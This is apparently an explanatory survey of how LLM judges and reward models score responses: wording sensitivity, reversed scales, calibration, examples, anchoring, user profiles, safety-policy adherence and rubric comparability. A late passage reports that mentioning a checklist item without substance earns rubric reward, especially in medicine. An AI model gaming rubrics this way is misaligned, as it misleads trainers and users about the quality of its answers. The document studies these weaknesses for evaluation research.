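Scores from two wordings can correlate about equally well with human ratings and still rank the responses differently. GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.567 in ascending order and 0.584 in descending order. Given only those figures, the two sets of scores could correlate with each other at anything from −0.34 to 1. The study doesn't report the actual correlation, but it is surely near the top of that range, since three quarters of the scores were identical.

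The study also lacks a control for noise. The researchers set the judges' temperature to 0, which makes a model choose its most likely next word every time, but scores can still vary between runs at this setting. Some of the scores in the table might have changed if the researchers had run the standard prompt again.

### Attached reference answers

For most judges, adding a reference answer with the top score changed more scores than any other edit. It also brought the correlation with human ratings to its highest level or close to it. Some of the changes can be corrections, so a large number of changed scores is not always a bad sign.

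When the reference answer had a lower score, DeepSeek-V3 and both Qwen judges instead tended to give scores close to the reference's. Suppose a judge moves every score a quarter of the way towards a reference score of 2. A 5 becomes 4.25 and a 3 becomes 2.75, so the scale factor is 0.75 and the offset is 0.5. Calibration could reverse this shift, except where rounding had created ties.

However, the score on the reference may not be the cause. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote a different text for each score from 1 to 4, so the quality of the reference changed along with its label. Testing the same text with different labels would separate the effect of the label from the effect of the text. Each prompt also has its own reference answer, so the reference's effect on scores may vary between prompts. If it does, a single correction for all prompts would fail.

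### Reversing the scale

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, kept the criteria but reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant very poor. They converted each reversed score back with

converted score = (lowest score + highest score) − reversed score

On a five-point scale, subtracting the reversed score from 6 converts it back to the normal scale. A response that gets a 4 on the normal scale should therefore get a 2 on the reversed one.

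They also ran the normal prompt twice to measure noise. Their main measure is

gap = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

where agreement is the share of responses that get exactly the same score. On SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries, Gemma-4-31B agreed with itself 97.7 percent of the time when the prompt stayed the same and 80.8 percent when the scale was reversed, a gap of 16.9 points. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 86.2 and 81.9 percent, a gap of about 4 points. Without the repeated run, the two judges would have looked equally sensitive to the reversal.

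The table shows the gap in percentage points for all seven judges. MT-Bench used a ten-point scale, which makes exact agreement harder, so its figures aren't comparable with the others.

| Judge | SummEval | BiGGen Bench | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.9 | 12.3 | 33.3 | 14.0 | 22.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 7.7 | 4.4 | 12.4 | 2.2 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 4.9 | 6.4 | 15.0 | 1.1 | 6.3 |
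| Qwen3.5-27B | 2.7 | 5.3 | 12.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.9 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 16.1 | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 4.2 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 1.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 15.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 |

The gap was positive in 34 of the 35 cases. In 25 of them, it exceeded 2 points and its 95 percent confidence interval was entirely above zero. The estimates were least precise for the three GPT models available only through OpenAI's API.

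Li and colleagues concluded that larger judges are more stable, but their comparison couldn't distinguish sensitivity to wording from noise. With noise taken into account, the larger Qwen3.5 model had a bigger gap than the smaller one on four of the five benchmarks.

The size of the effect also seems to depend on the criterion. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest gap on consistency, which asks whether the article supports the summary's claims, and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest judges are steadier when they can check a criterion against a text. Safety doesn't fit this pattern, because it was one of the most affected categories on BiGGen Bench even though its criteria are fairly explicit.

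A preference for certain numbers could explain a gap like this. Suppose a judge would give a response the score *q*, but moves every number it prints a fraction *w* of the way towards a favorite number *m*. On a five-point scale, the two directions then give

normal score = (1 − *w*) × *q* + *w* × *m*

converted reversed score = (1 − *w*) × *q* + *w* × (6 − *m*)

The difference is *w* × (2*m* − 6), whatever the value of *q*. If the favorite number is 4 and *w* is 0.25, every response scores half a point higher on the normal scale. Calibration can remove this constant offset. The scale factor, 1 − *w*, is the same in both directions, so reversing the scale can't reveal that the judge compresses its scores. A judge whose favorite number is 3 would show no difference.

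Exact agreement can't show whether real judges behave this way, because an offset and a reordering can lower it by the same amount. Rankings provide some evidence. Kim and colleagues ranked the systems that wrote the SummEval summaries by average score, once for each direction. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite, ranged from 0.82 to 0.96. For six of the seven judges, it was within 0.03 of the τ between two normal runs. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, whose τ was 0.82 between directions and about 0.91 between repeated runs. For most judges, reversal changed many individual scores but affected the ranking of systems little more than repeating a normal run did. A common offset would produce this result, but so would reorderings that average out over many summaries.

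The results on BiGGen Bench were less reassuring, since the direction changed which system ranked first for two of the seven judges. But the benchmark has only four systems, so swapping two adjacent systems in the ranking is enough to lower τ from 1 to 0.67.

RewardBench provides evidence about individual responses because the judge scores the two responses in each pair separately. Gemma-4-31B's accuracy was about 2.7 percentage points higher when two reversed runs were averaged than when two normal runs were. Shifting every score by the same amount can't change which response scores higher, so the reversal must have changed some comparisons. Some of these changes may involve ties, which count as half correct and can't be separated by calibration.

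### Averaging over wordings

The simplest remedy is to score every response in both directions and average the results. In the favorite-number example, the average is (1 − *w*) × *q* + 3*w*, which no longer depends on the favorite number but is still compressed toward 3.

Kim and colleagues found that averaging improved agreement with human ratings over a single normal run in 13 of 14 cases, raising τ by 0.003 to 0.040. On the three benchmarks made up of pairs, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 cases. But the average uses twice as many runs, and repeating one wording also reduces noise, so the extra runs may explain some of the improvement.

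They therefore compared a mixture of one normal and one reversed run with two runs in the same direction, for four judges on five benchmarks. The mixture was not clearly better than both two normal runs and two reversed runs in any of the 20 cases. For Gemma-4-31B on RewardBench, it beat two normal runs by 2.8 points but two reversed runs by only 0.2. Much of the benefit of averaging may therefore come from repetition, or from including a wording that happens to suit the judge. These results cover only reversed scales, so averaging over paraphrases could work better or worse.

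Averaging a response's scores across wordings can still make scores comparable if every response gets the same wordings, because the whole set is then a shared context. Picking one wording at random for each response doesn't have this advantage.

If rewording only changes how a judge uses the scale, calibration may work better than a plain average. In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) combined ten judges that each scored a different quality, such as truthfulness or clarity. They then distorted the scores to imitate rewording, making them harsher, more generous or less extreme. The accuracy of a plain average, measured by R², fell by up to 40 percent. Models that had learned to weight or adjust each judge's scores stayed fairly accurate.

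The distortions preserved the order of each judge's scores by design. The experiment therefore shows that calibration can handle rewordings that preserve order, but it doesn't show whether real rewordings do. R² is also lower when an average is too high or too low by the same amount on every response, even though the ranking stays the same.

### Fixing the rubric and requiring evidence

Another approach is to interpret the rubric once and reuse that interpretation for every response. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) does this with a three-stage method called Rulers.

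First, a language model turns the rubric into a checklist, which the software saves and uses unchanged for the whole task. The judge then marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. It must support its scores with quotations where the criterion allows, and a program checks that each quotation appears in the text. The marks for each trait are then added up. If a trait has four items marked 2, 2, 1 and 0, the total is 5 out of 8, or 62.5 percent, which becomes a 4 on a scale from 1 to 6. Finally, a calibration step fitted on 200 human-rated examples converts the results to the human scale.

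Hong and colleagues measured agreement with human scores using quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and penalizes large errors most. Rulers beat four other scoring methods in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and judge. The other methods had no calibration step, so the researchers added one to each in a separate test with GPT-4o-mini.

| Dataset | Direct scoring | Direct scoring with calibration | Rulers |
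|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Essays by English learners (DREsS) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Text written from data (WebNLG) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Calibration alone provided about a third of the improvement on the two essay datasets and more than half on the others. Removing the fixed checklist from the full method lowered agreement by 0.02 to 0.07, and removing the evidence requirement lowered it by 0.02 to 0.05. Several of these drops are within the margin of error.

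To test sensitivity to wording, the researchers reversed the order of the rubric and paraphrased it. Agreement with human scores stayed fairly stable for Rulers but tended to shift more for methods that rely more directly on the rubric's text. Rulers' advantage was smaller on WebNLG, where the rubric is short and simple.

They also had the language model write five checklists from the same rubric. The checklists' agreement with people ranged from 0.70 to 0.71 on ASAP 2.0 and from 0.35 to 0.41 on SummHF. Neither test shows whether individual texts kept their scores, because two checklists can agree equally well with people and still rank particular texts differently. Saving one checklist avoids this problem within a task because every response is then scored under the same instructions. If the team later writes a new checklist, the team still has to find out whether old and new scores are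 comparable.

### Training on varied rubrics

A developer can also train the scorer on many rubrics so that it depends less on any particular phrasing. In *R3*, Anugraha, Tang and colleagues (2025) drew training examples from 45 datasets and gave each example a rubric, an explanation and a score. For choices between two responses and for true-or-false judgments, they picked one of three phrasings of the rubric at random. For scores from 1 to 5, they used the dataset's own rubric or had a language model write one.

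Removing rubrics from the training data lowered accuracy from 83.5 to 76.3 percent on RM-Bench and from 91.9 to 85.1 percent on a set of true-or-false reasoning questions. The models also worked with new rubrics. On FeedbackBench, whose rubrics don't overlap with the training data, the largest Qwen version's scores had a τ of 0.72 with the reference scores, compared with 0.67 before training.

None of these tests scores the same response under two wordings, so they don't show how much the random phrasings helped. The phrasings were also close paraphrases, and the 1-to-5 rubrics had no such variants. A model trained this way might apply unfamiliar criteria well and still give different scores when someone reverses the scale.

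### Testing a particular judge

A developer can test whether rewording changes a particular judge's scores by scoring a sample of responses twice with wording A and twice with wording B, using the same settings as in real use. The sample should include several responses to each prompt. The difference between the average scores estimates the offset, and the ratio of the standard deviations estimates the scale factor if the scores are about equally noisy under both wordings.

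To check for reordering, the developer compares three correlations: between the two A runs (*r*ₐₐ), between the two B runs (*r*ᵦᵦ), and between an A run and a B run (*r*ₐᵦ). A standard correction for noise gives

corrected correlation = *r*ₐᵦ / √(*r*ₐₐ × *r*ᵦᵦ)

Suppose repeated runs correlate at 0.90 for wording A and 0.80 for wording B. If the correlation between the two wordings is 0.84, the corrected value is 0.99, so the wordings rank the responses almost identically apart from noise, and calibration should be enough. If the correlation between wordings is 0.60, the corrected value is 0.71, and the wordings rank the responses differently even after accounting for noise.

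The developer should calculate this both for the whole sample and within each prompt. If the value is near 1 within prompts but lower overall, the new wording probably adds a different offset to each prompt. It is then safe to choose the best response to a prompt by score, but a filter that pools prompts needs a separate correction for each prompt. If the value is also low within prompts, a team that changed its wording halfway through a batch has to rescore the first half with the new wording.

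## Does a response keep its score when examples, other answers or user details are added?

Rewording the instructions gives a judge no new information, so any change in the score is a mistake. Examples, other answers and user details do add information, so sometimes the score should change. For example, a page of technical terms may suit an engineer but not a beginner. Experiments that keep the response fixed and vary only the material shown with it can measure whether the score changes, but it takes a separate test to tell whether it should have.

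### Examples with yes or no verdicts

Ahmad and colleagues tested a small judge on answers about videos. It accepted far more of them when three of the four examples in its prompt were accepted answers. The table also includes two balanced sets of examples and the judge's errors on 200 answers from each of two datasets. An error is a verdict that differs from the human annotators' verdict.

| Accepted and rejected examples | NExT-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected | MSVD-QA: accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
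|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 | 64.0% | 31 | 30 |
| 2 and 2, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 | 61.5% | 35 | 39 |
| 2 and 2, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 | 66.0% | 32 | 27 |
| 3 and 1 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 | 83.0% | 52 | 13 |
| Human annotators | 56.5% | | | 63.5% | | |

With three rejected examples, acceptance stayed 1.5 and 0.5 points above the human rate. A symmetrical effect would have pulled it well below that rate, because the two skewed sets are equally far from balance. Ahmad and colleagues therefore call the effect directional. In the range they tested, skewed examples could inflate a system's measured accuracy but not deflate it. They tested only one set for each skew, so another set with three rejected examples, or one with four, might still lower acceptance.

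The researchers' explanation is that the judge is already biased towards yes, so accepted examples strengthen the bias while rejected examples first have to overcome it. The results with balanced sets give this little support, because the judge then accepted slightly fewer answers than people did on NExT-QA and about as many on MSVD-QA. The researchers didn't record the probabilities the judge assigned to yes and no, which would test the explanation directly.

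The error counts show that the lenient examples acted much like an offset, raising the log-odds of a yes by a similar amount whether the answer was right or wrong. On NExT-QA, people accepted 113 answers and rejected 87. Moving from the strict set to the lenient one raised the judge's acceptance rate from 73 to 94 percent for the answers people accepted, and from 38 to 76 percent for those they rejected. In log-odds, these increases are 1.7 and 1.6. On MSVD-QA they are 1.0 and 1.2. A developer could probably correct most of this shift by raising the threshold for acceptance, but would need to have stored the judge's probability of yes, not just its verdicts.

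Balanced examples prevent the inflation, but they don't make individual verdicts stable. The judge accepted 111 of the NExT-QA answers with one balanced set and 110 with the other, but the error counts imply that at least 13 of the 200 verdicts differed between the two sets.

Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the examples and averaging the results over at least four sets of them. With only one example in the prompt, measured accuracy on the full NExT-QA test ranged from 53 to 71 percent across five draws. The model that wrote the answers also saw the example, so some of the spread may come from differences in the answers themselves. Scores are comparable only if every response is also scored with the same sets of examples, because averaging over different draws for each response doesn't fully remove the examples' effect.

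### A scored example to steady the scale

An example can also include a numerical score, meant to show the judge what a 3 or an 8 looks like, but this score may pull the judge's other scores towards it. In experiments by Li and colleagues, scored reference answers substantially changed how often judges gave each score.

*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* tests whether showing a judge an example response improves its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with four responses to each query. The judge, GPT-5.4, scored every response from 1 to 10 and was counted as right only if the correct response scored higher than the other three. The researchers tried showing it a good response, a bad response, one of each, and a response from a different category of query.

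| Example in the prompt | Correct choices, one score per response | Correct choices, average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| Good response | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| Bad response | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| Response from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one score per response, every kind of example helped a little, though the baseline has a margin of error of 2.1 points. With eight scores, the examples made almost no difference. The researchers conclude that averaging the eight scores had already removed the noise that an example helps reduce. Ties are a large part of that noise, since without an example they occurred on 20.4 percent of queries when each response had one score and 4.5 percent when it had eight.

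The four responses to each query shared an example, so these results can't show whether adding an example makes scores more consistent across queries, which was the reason for trying it. The procedure might even make scores less comparable across queries, because the score on each query's example came from a single noisy run.

An example from another category worked about as well as one from the same category, so a developer could probably use one fixed example for every query with little loss of accuracy. Every response in the pool would then be scored with the same example, but the example's effect might still depend on how closely it resembles each query. Checking that would require human ratings for many queries.

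### Earlier scores and other people's answers

Sometimes the added context includes an earlier score for the response itself or for a previous draft. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, the judge saw either no history, a note that the response was a revision, or a note with an attempt number and an earlier score. The earlier score was always too low for acceptance, so the experiment can't show whether a high one would raise the new score. The attempt number always appeared with the earlier score, so the experiment also can't separate their effects.

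Other answers are harder to keep out of the prompt when several models discuss a question before one gives the final answer. A judge may then read the discussion as well as the answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated the discussion's effect on the answer from its effect on the judge. A model answered a question alone, read the simulated views of six named people, and answered again. The six all gave the correct answer, all gave the same wrong answer, or split evenly. Each judge then rated the second answer for truthfulness from 1 to 5, once without seeing the six views and once with them.

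The discussion did change the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, a separate classifier estimated how strongly the answers supported the wrong claim. The average was 14 percent when the model answered again without reading any views, and 33 percent when all six people were wrong. A lower rating after a bad discussion can therefore reflect a worse answer. Rating the same answer twice removes this change and leaves only the judge's reaction.

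The researchers estimated the reaction with a model in which seeing the discussion adds an amount to the log-odds of a higher rating:

γ × *d*, where *d* is 1 if all six people are correct, 0 if they are split, and −1 if all six are wrong

Each judge has its own γ. A positive value means the judge rates an answer higher alongside correct views and lower alongside wrong ones. For Mistral-7B on TruthfulQA, γ was 0.64, so six correct views multiplied the odds of a higher rating by 1.9 and six wrong views divided them by 1.9.

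| Judge | γ, TruthfulQA | γ, MMLU-Pro | γ, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.01 | 0.26 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.24 | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.33 | −0.04 | −0.45 |

GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini, tested only on TruthfulQA, also had negative values. A correction fitted to Mistral would make Gemma's ratings worse, and one fitted to Qwen on one set of questions would be wrong for another. Averaging the judges could hide the problem because the opposite effects on them would partly cancel.

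The sign of γ isn't enough to tell whether a judge was misled. It could be negative because the judge rates an answer higher for repeating the group's mistake, or because it rates a sound answer higher beside six bad ones. Guerra and colleagues point out that their model doesn't account for whether the answer agrees with the discussion. The model also has no term for an effect common to all three kinds of discussion, so γ could be zero even for a judge that lowered every rating by the same amount whenever it was shown other views.

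### The effect of an answer key

An answer key is also an added answer, and it should change a judge's ratings if the judge didn't know the facts. Guerra and colleagues had the four judges in the table rate a correct and a wrong answer to each of 1,500 questions, with and without the key.

| | Without the key | With the key |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rated 4 or 5 | 73.3% | 97.5% |
| Average rating of correct answers | 3.91 | 4.90 |
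| Average rating of wrong answers | 2.32 | 1.60 |

Providing the key widened the gap between the averages from 1.59 to 3.30 points, but multiplying the original ratings by about 2.1 wouldn't have the same effect. Without the key, about a quarter of the correct answers got a 3 or less, so some must have scored no higher than wrong answers. An adjustment that preserves the order of the ratings can't raise those correct answers above the wrong ones.

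The comparison exaggerates how much a key would help with ordinary answers. When the key was added, the instructions also changed from judging truthfulness to judging consistency with the key. The correct answer was identical to the key, so the judges only had to recognize a match. An answer that expressed the same fact in other words would be a harder test.

Even so, the results matter for anyone who has a key for only some questions. Correct answers scored about a point higher with the key than without it, so a filter that kept everything rated 4 or more would discard far more correct answers on the questions without a key. The judges also applied different standards. Without the discussion or the key, their agreement on identical answers was only 0.235 on Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

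### User profiles

Reward models also react to descriptions of the user. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer 127 questions without information about the user. Three reward models then scored each answer with no user profile and with each of six psychological profiles. The profiles, which the researchers derived from Reddit posts, described each user's personality, values, motivation and attitude to risk.

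The condition explained 7 to 30 percent of the variance in scores, depending on the reward model. The table shows how many standard deviations each profile moved the average score from the score with no profile.

| Profile | Skywork | DeBERTa-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed and vulnerable | −1.12 | −1.08 | +0.76 |
| Driven and assertive | −1.02 | −1.11 | +0.31 |
| Supportive and conventional | −1.02 | −0.90 | +0.58 |
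| Risk-seeking and detached | −1.12 | −1.16 | +0.61 |
| Nonconformist and skeptical | −1.07 | −0.89 | +0.71 |
| Self-actualized | −1.09 | −0.91 | +0.77 |

Harry and colleagues emphasize the distressed user, whose profile raised scores from ArmoRM and lowered those from the other two models. They warn that the choice of reward model could accidentally determine whether a language model learns to serve such users well. But for each reward model, every profile moved scores in the same direction, and Skywork's six shifts differ by only 0.10. Most of the effect seems to come from adding any profile, and less from its content. The experiment didn't test neutral text of similar length, so it can't show whether any long preface would have the same effect.

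If the shift were the same for every answer, it would not affect a choice among several answers for one user. It would matter to a service that had profiles for only some users and pooled all their conversations. If Skywork's scores were normally distributed, adding a profile that lowered them by 1.1 standard deviations would move an average answer to about the 14th percentile of the scores without profiles. A filter would then discard mostly answers to users with profiles, even though the other users got the same answers.

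Harry and colleagues treat all these shifts as errors, on the principle that a response's quality shouldn't depend on who the user is. That principle is hard to accept in full, because they chose 50 of their own questions so that the best advice would depend on the user. These are everyday dilemmas, such as whether to confront a friend about problematic behavior. The condition explained 22 to 60 percent of the variance on the dilemmas and 3 to 23 percent on the other questions, which asked for opinions on politics and society.

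A generic answer may deserve a lower score when the scorer is given details about the user that the answer doesn't reflect. That could justify part of the drop under DeBERTa-RM and Skywork, even though the drop was similar for all six users. ArmoRM's increases are harder to justify this way. The experiment used only one answer to each question, so it can't show whether a profile would have raised the score of an answer that suited the user.

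### Context that should change the score

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a test in which the context should always matter. It contains 1,097 sets of four responses that handle the same request in different styles, such as formal and terse or casual and long. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the best of the four. In a set that explains armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

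A scorer that ignored these differences would rank the four responses the same way every time, so it would choose correctly for exactly 25 percent of prompts and get exactly 50 percent of pairs right. Among 24 reward models and judges, the best result was 49.27 percent for choosing among four responses and 69.97 percent for pairs. An offset added by a prompt can't affect either figure, because every comparison is made under a single prompt. The scorers therefore did use the context to reorder the responses, but far less reliably than the test requires.

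Some of the shortfall may come from the test. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, and people inspected only a fifth of the sets, so some prompts may not have one clear best response.

Zhou and Li also wrote two paraphrases of each prompt, which shouldn't change how the responses rank. The reward model with the best accuracy on pairs ranked all four responses identically under all three versions of the prompt 58 percent of the time. Two language models trained with direct preference optimization were about as consistent, at 56 and 59 percent, but they chose the right response for only 30 and 31 percent of prompts. A scorer that ignored the prompt would be perfectly consistent, so consistency is a good sign only when the context doesn't affect quality.

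Safety judges are a clearer case of too little change. In *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) asked 13 judges to mark users' requests as safe or unsafe. One experiment added explanations of recent slang or events mentioned in the requests. On 194 English requests with terms from after July 2024, the explanations raised the judges' average F1 score by 0.06. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a judge catches more unsafe requests with fewer false alarms. Explanations taken from other requests caused no notable drop, so the judges mostly distinguished useful facts from irrelevant ones.

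On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, even the relevant explanations did not consistently help. The researchers think most judges already knew the regional terms. Consistent with this, judges changed their verdicts more often across both collections when a request contained words that are rare in web text.

The judges responded much less to new rules. Alloula and colleagues wrote two variants of their safety policy. Under the first, any mention of self-harm counted as safe and any mention of sexual content as unsafe, while under the second, every mention of a sensitive topic counted as unsafe. On the multilingual requests, these policies required changing more than 15 percent of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5 percent on average. Removing the original policy had almost no effect on accuracy, so the judges had probably been applying what they learned in training.

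The judges could follow the rules better than this. When they used the same rules to sort requests into classes 1 and 2, with no mention of safety, they changed more than twice as many verdicts and became more accurate. Most could also apply an absurd policy that only ball sports were unsafe. Their learned idea of safety seems to have overridden instructions they could otherwise follow.

A judge may therefore keep applying the old standard after a team adopts a stricter policy, so the team can't conclude that old and new results are comparable just because most verdicts stay the same. Testing the judge on ordinary cases wouldn't reveal this problem. Across the 13 judges, how much a judge responded to new facts didn't predict how much it responded to new rules, and neither predicted its accuracy.

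### Telling a justified shift from an unjustified one

These studies suggest a test in three steps. It starts with two responses and two contexts, chosen so that response A suits context *a* and response B suits context *b*. If *s* is the score, the amount by which the scorer responds to the match between response and context is

match effect = [*s*(A, *a*) − *s*(B, *a*)] − [*s*(A, *b*) − *s*(B, *b*)]

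Suppose A is a technical answer, B is a plain one, and the two contexts describe an expert and a beginner. For the expert, A scores 4.0 and B scores 3.0. For the beginner, A scores 2.0 and B scores 3.5. Each answer scores higher than the other in the context it suits. The match effect is A's lead over B for the expert minus its lead for the beginner, or 1.0 − (−1.5) = 2.5. An offset that shifts both scores in a context equally can't produce this result, because it cancels when B's score is subtracted from A's. If people agree about which answer suits whom, a match effect near zero means that the scores don't reflect a difference that should matter.

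The average score also fell, from 3.5 for the expert to 2.75 for the beginner. The second step is to measure how much of this drop comes from the mere presence of a description. The developer replaces the description with a placebo, a text of the same length and format but unrelated to the question, such as a profile of the user's taste in music. If both scores are 0.75 lower with the placebo than with the expert's profile, the whole drop is probably an unjustified offset. If they are only 0.10 lower, the other 0.65 may be justified, since both answers could be less useful to a beginner.

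An outside standard has to settle what remains. The third step is therefore to measure how much the standard changes between the two contexts and subtract this from the change in the judge's score:

unjustified shift = change in the judge's score − change in the standard

Both changes must be measured on the same scale. The developer should also repeat each measurement in an unchanged context to avoid mistaking ordinary noise for a shift. The right standard depends on what the score is meant to measure.

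| Added material | When the score should change | Outside standard |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | When they show a level of strictness that people have chosen | Ratings from people who apply that level |
| Other people's answers | When they contain evidence about whether the response is true | An answer key or a check of the facts |
| User profile | When the score measures how well the response suits that user | Ratings from that user or similar ones |
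| Explanation of an unfamiliar term | When the term affects the verdict | Ratings from people who know the term |
| New policy | When the old and new policies disagree about the case | Verdicts from people who apply the new policy |

In the experiment with yes and no examples, the answers and the annotators' verdicts stayed the same, so the standard didn't change and the whole 28-point difference on NExT-QA between the strict and lenient sets was unjustified. With the new safety policies, the standard changed more than the judges' verdicts did. Counting changed verdicts would have ranked these two cases in the wrong order, because the judge that changed more should not have changed.

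Added material can influence people too, so human ratings aren't always a safe standard. Guerra and colleagues cite earlier research in which seeing a rating shifted the ratings people gave afterwards. Raters who check how a discussion affects a judge should therefore not read the discussion themselves. The researchers suggest that judges could also rate an answer before reading the discussion, then report whether reading it changes the rating. Keeping both ratings preserves a score that can be compared with those of systems that had no discussion.

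Even a justified change in a score can make it unsuitable for some comparisons. If a plain answer earns a 4 for a beginner and a technical one earns a 4 for an expert, the two answers may serve their readers equally well, so the scores are useful for checking whether a service treats both kinds of user equally. But they don't show which answer is more accurate or complete. A developer choosing between them on those grounds has to score both again without the user profiles.

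## Can scores from different rubrics be compared?

Many developers now write a separate rubric for every prompt, so the criteria differ between prompts, not only the wording. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,100 tasks in finance and law, each with its own list of 10 to 30 criteria. An answer about a merger and an answer about a bank's cash reserves can both score 0.6 without sharing any criteria.

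### Dividing by the total weight

Each PRBench criterion has a weight from −10 to 10. Positive criteria describe what a good response contains. Negative criteria describe mistakes, such as discussing a tax rule that has nothing to do with the question. A judge decides which criteria describe the response, and the usual score is

score = (sum of the weights of the criteria that describe the response) / (sum of all the positive weights)

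Suppose a rubric has positive criteria worth 10, 7 and 3 and one mistake worth −5. A response that meets the first and third criteria and makes the mistake scores (10 + 3 − 5) / 20 = 0.40.

Without the division, long rubrics would produce larger totals than short ones. *RAR²* (2026) uses the same formula to reward a model during training and states that the division "makes rewards comparable across prompts with different rubric counts or weights".

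Akyürek and colleagues also propose a version that adjusts for the lowest possible score. If *S* is the sum of the weights that describe the response, *P* the total of the positive weights and *N* the total size of the negative ones, then

adjusted score = (*S* + *N*) / (*P* + *N*)

The response above gets an adjusted score of (8 + 5) / (20 + 5) = 0.52. The adjusted score is always between 0 and 1, while the usual score can be as low as −*N*/*P*. They say the adjustment makes scores more comparable across prompts. They also use it to compare categories of criteria, because some categories carry much more penalty weight than others.

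The adjustment also gives a response the same score whether the rubric penalizes a mistake or rewards avoiding it. Suppose the mistake worth −5 is replaced with a criterion worth 5 for avoiding it. The usual score of a response that earns 13 points and avoids the mistake then rises from 13/20 = 0.65 to 18/25 = 0.72, but its adjusted score is 0.72 both times. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get the same result by turning every penalty into a criterion for avoiding the mistake.

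However, the two formulas can disagree about which of two prompts got the better response. Since *S* equals *P* times the usual score,

adjusted score = [*P* / (*P* + *N*)] × usual score + *N* / (*P* + *N*)

The adjustment is therefore a scale factor and an offset that depend on the prompt. Suppose a response to prompt A scores 0.5 under a rubric without penalties, and a response to prompt B scores 0.4 under a rubric with 20 positive points and 20 penalty points. After the adjustment, the first response still scores 0.5, but the second scores 0.7. Because the adjustment reverses their order, at most one of the two formulas can have put the two prompts on the same scale.

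### The same range but different difficulty

Neither formula accounts for how hard the criteria are. In item response theory, the exam model described earlier, a response of quality 0 meets a criterion of difficulty −2 with probability 0.88 and one of difficulty 1 with probability 0.27, if both criteria have a discrimination of 1. Suppose one rubric contains only criteria of difficulty −2 and another only criteria of difficulty 1. Scores on both rubrics range from 0 to 1, but responses of quality 0 average 0.88 on the first and 0.27 on the second.

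| Quality of the response | Average score, easy rubric | Average score, hard rubric | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The difference between the two rubrics' scores varies with quality, so subtracting a constant offset wouldn't correct it. Raising quality from 0 to 1 adds 0.07 to the score under the easy rubric and 0.23 under the hard one. A benchmark that averages the two scores would count the same improvement about three times as much on the prompt with the hard rubric.

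Average scores on real benchmarks still vary widely between tasks after each score is divided by the maximum. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, converts scores to percentages of the maximum and defines each question's difficulty by its average percentage across 17 models. Akyürek and colleagues put the half of their tasks with the lowest average scores in a Hard subset. Two models trained a year later for *RAR²* also scored lower on that subset. The smaller model scored 43 percent on the other tasks and 21 percent on the Hard ones, while the larger scored 52 and 42 percent. Because the gap was 22 points for one model and 10 for the other, no single offset would align the two sets of tasks for both.

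Like the exam averages described earlier, these averages can't show whether low scores come from a hard test or weak answers, and neither can the pass rate on a single criterion.

Editing the answers gives clearer evidence about the rubrics. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) took an untrained model's answers to 300 prompts in each of four fields and inserted the name of a checklist item without analyzing it. In medicine, this earned 32 percent as much reward as adding real content that nobody had asked for. In dialogue it earned 13 percent as much, and in writing and science it produced no detectable gain. Medical rubrics seem to contain more criteria that a response can meet just by mentioning an item.

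The judge also affects how hard a criterion is to pass. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took responses that a judge had passed on a medical criterion and deleted whatever the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still passed 82 percent of the edited responses, and GPT-5.4-mini passed 70 percent. Vague wording makes these mistaken passes more likely. For example, a response that only notes that guidelines vary by region might pass "considers the patient's location" but should fail "asks for the patient's location".

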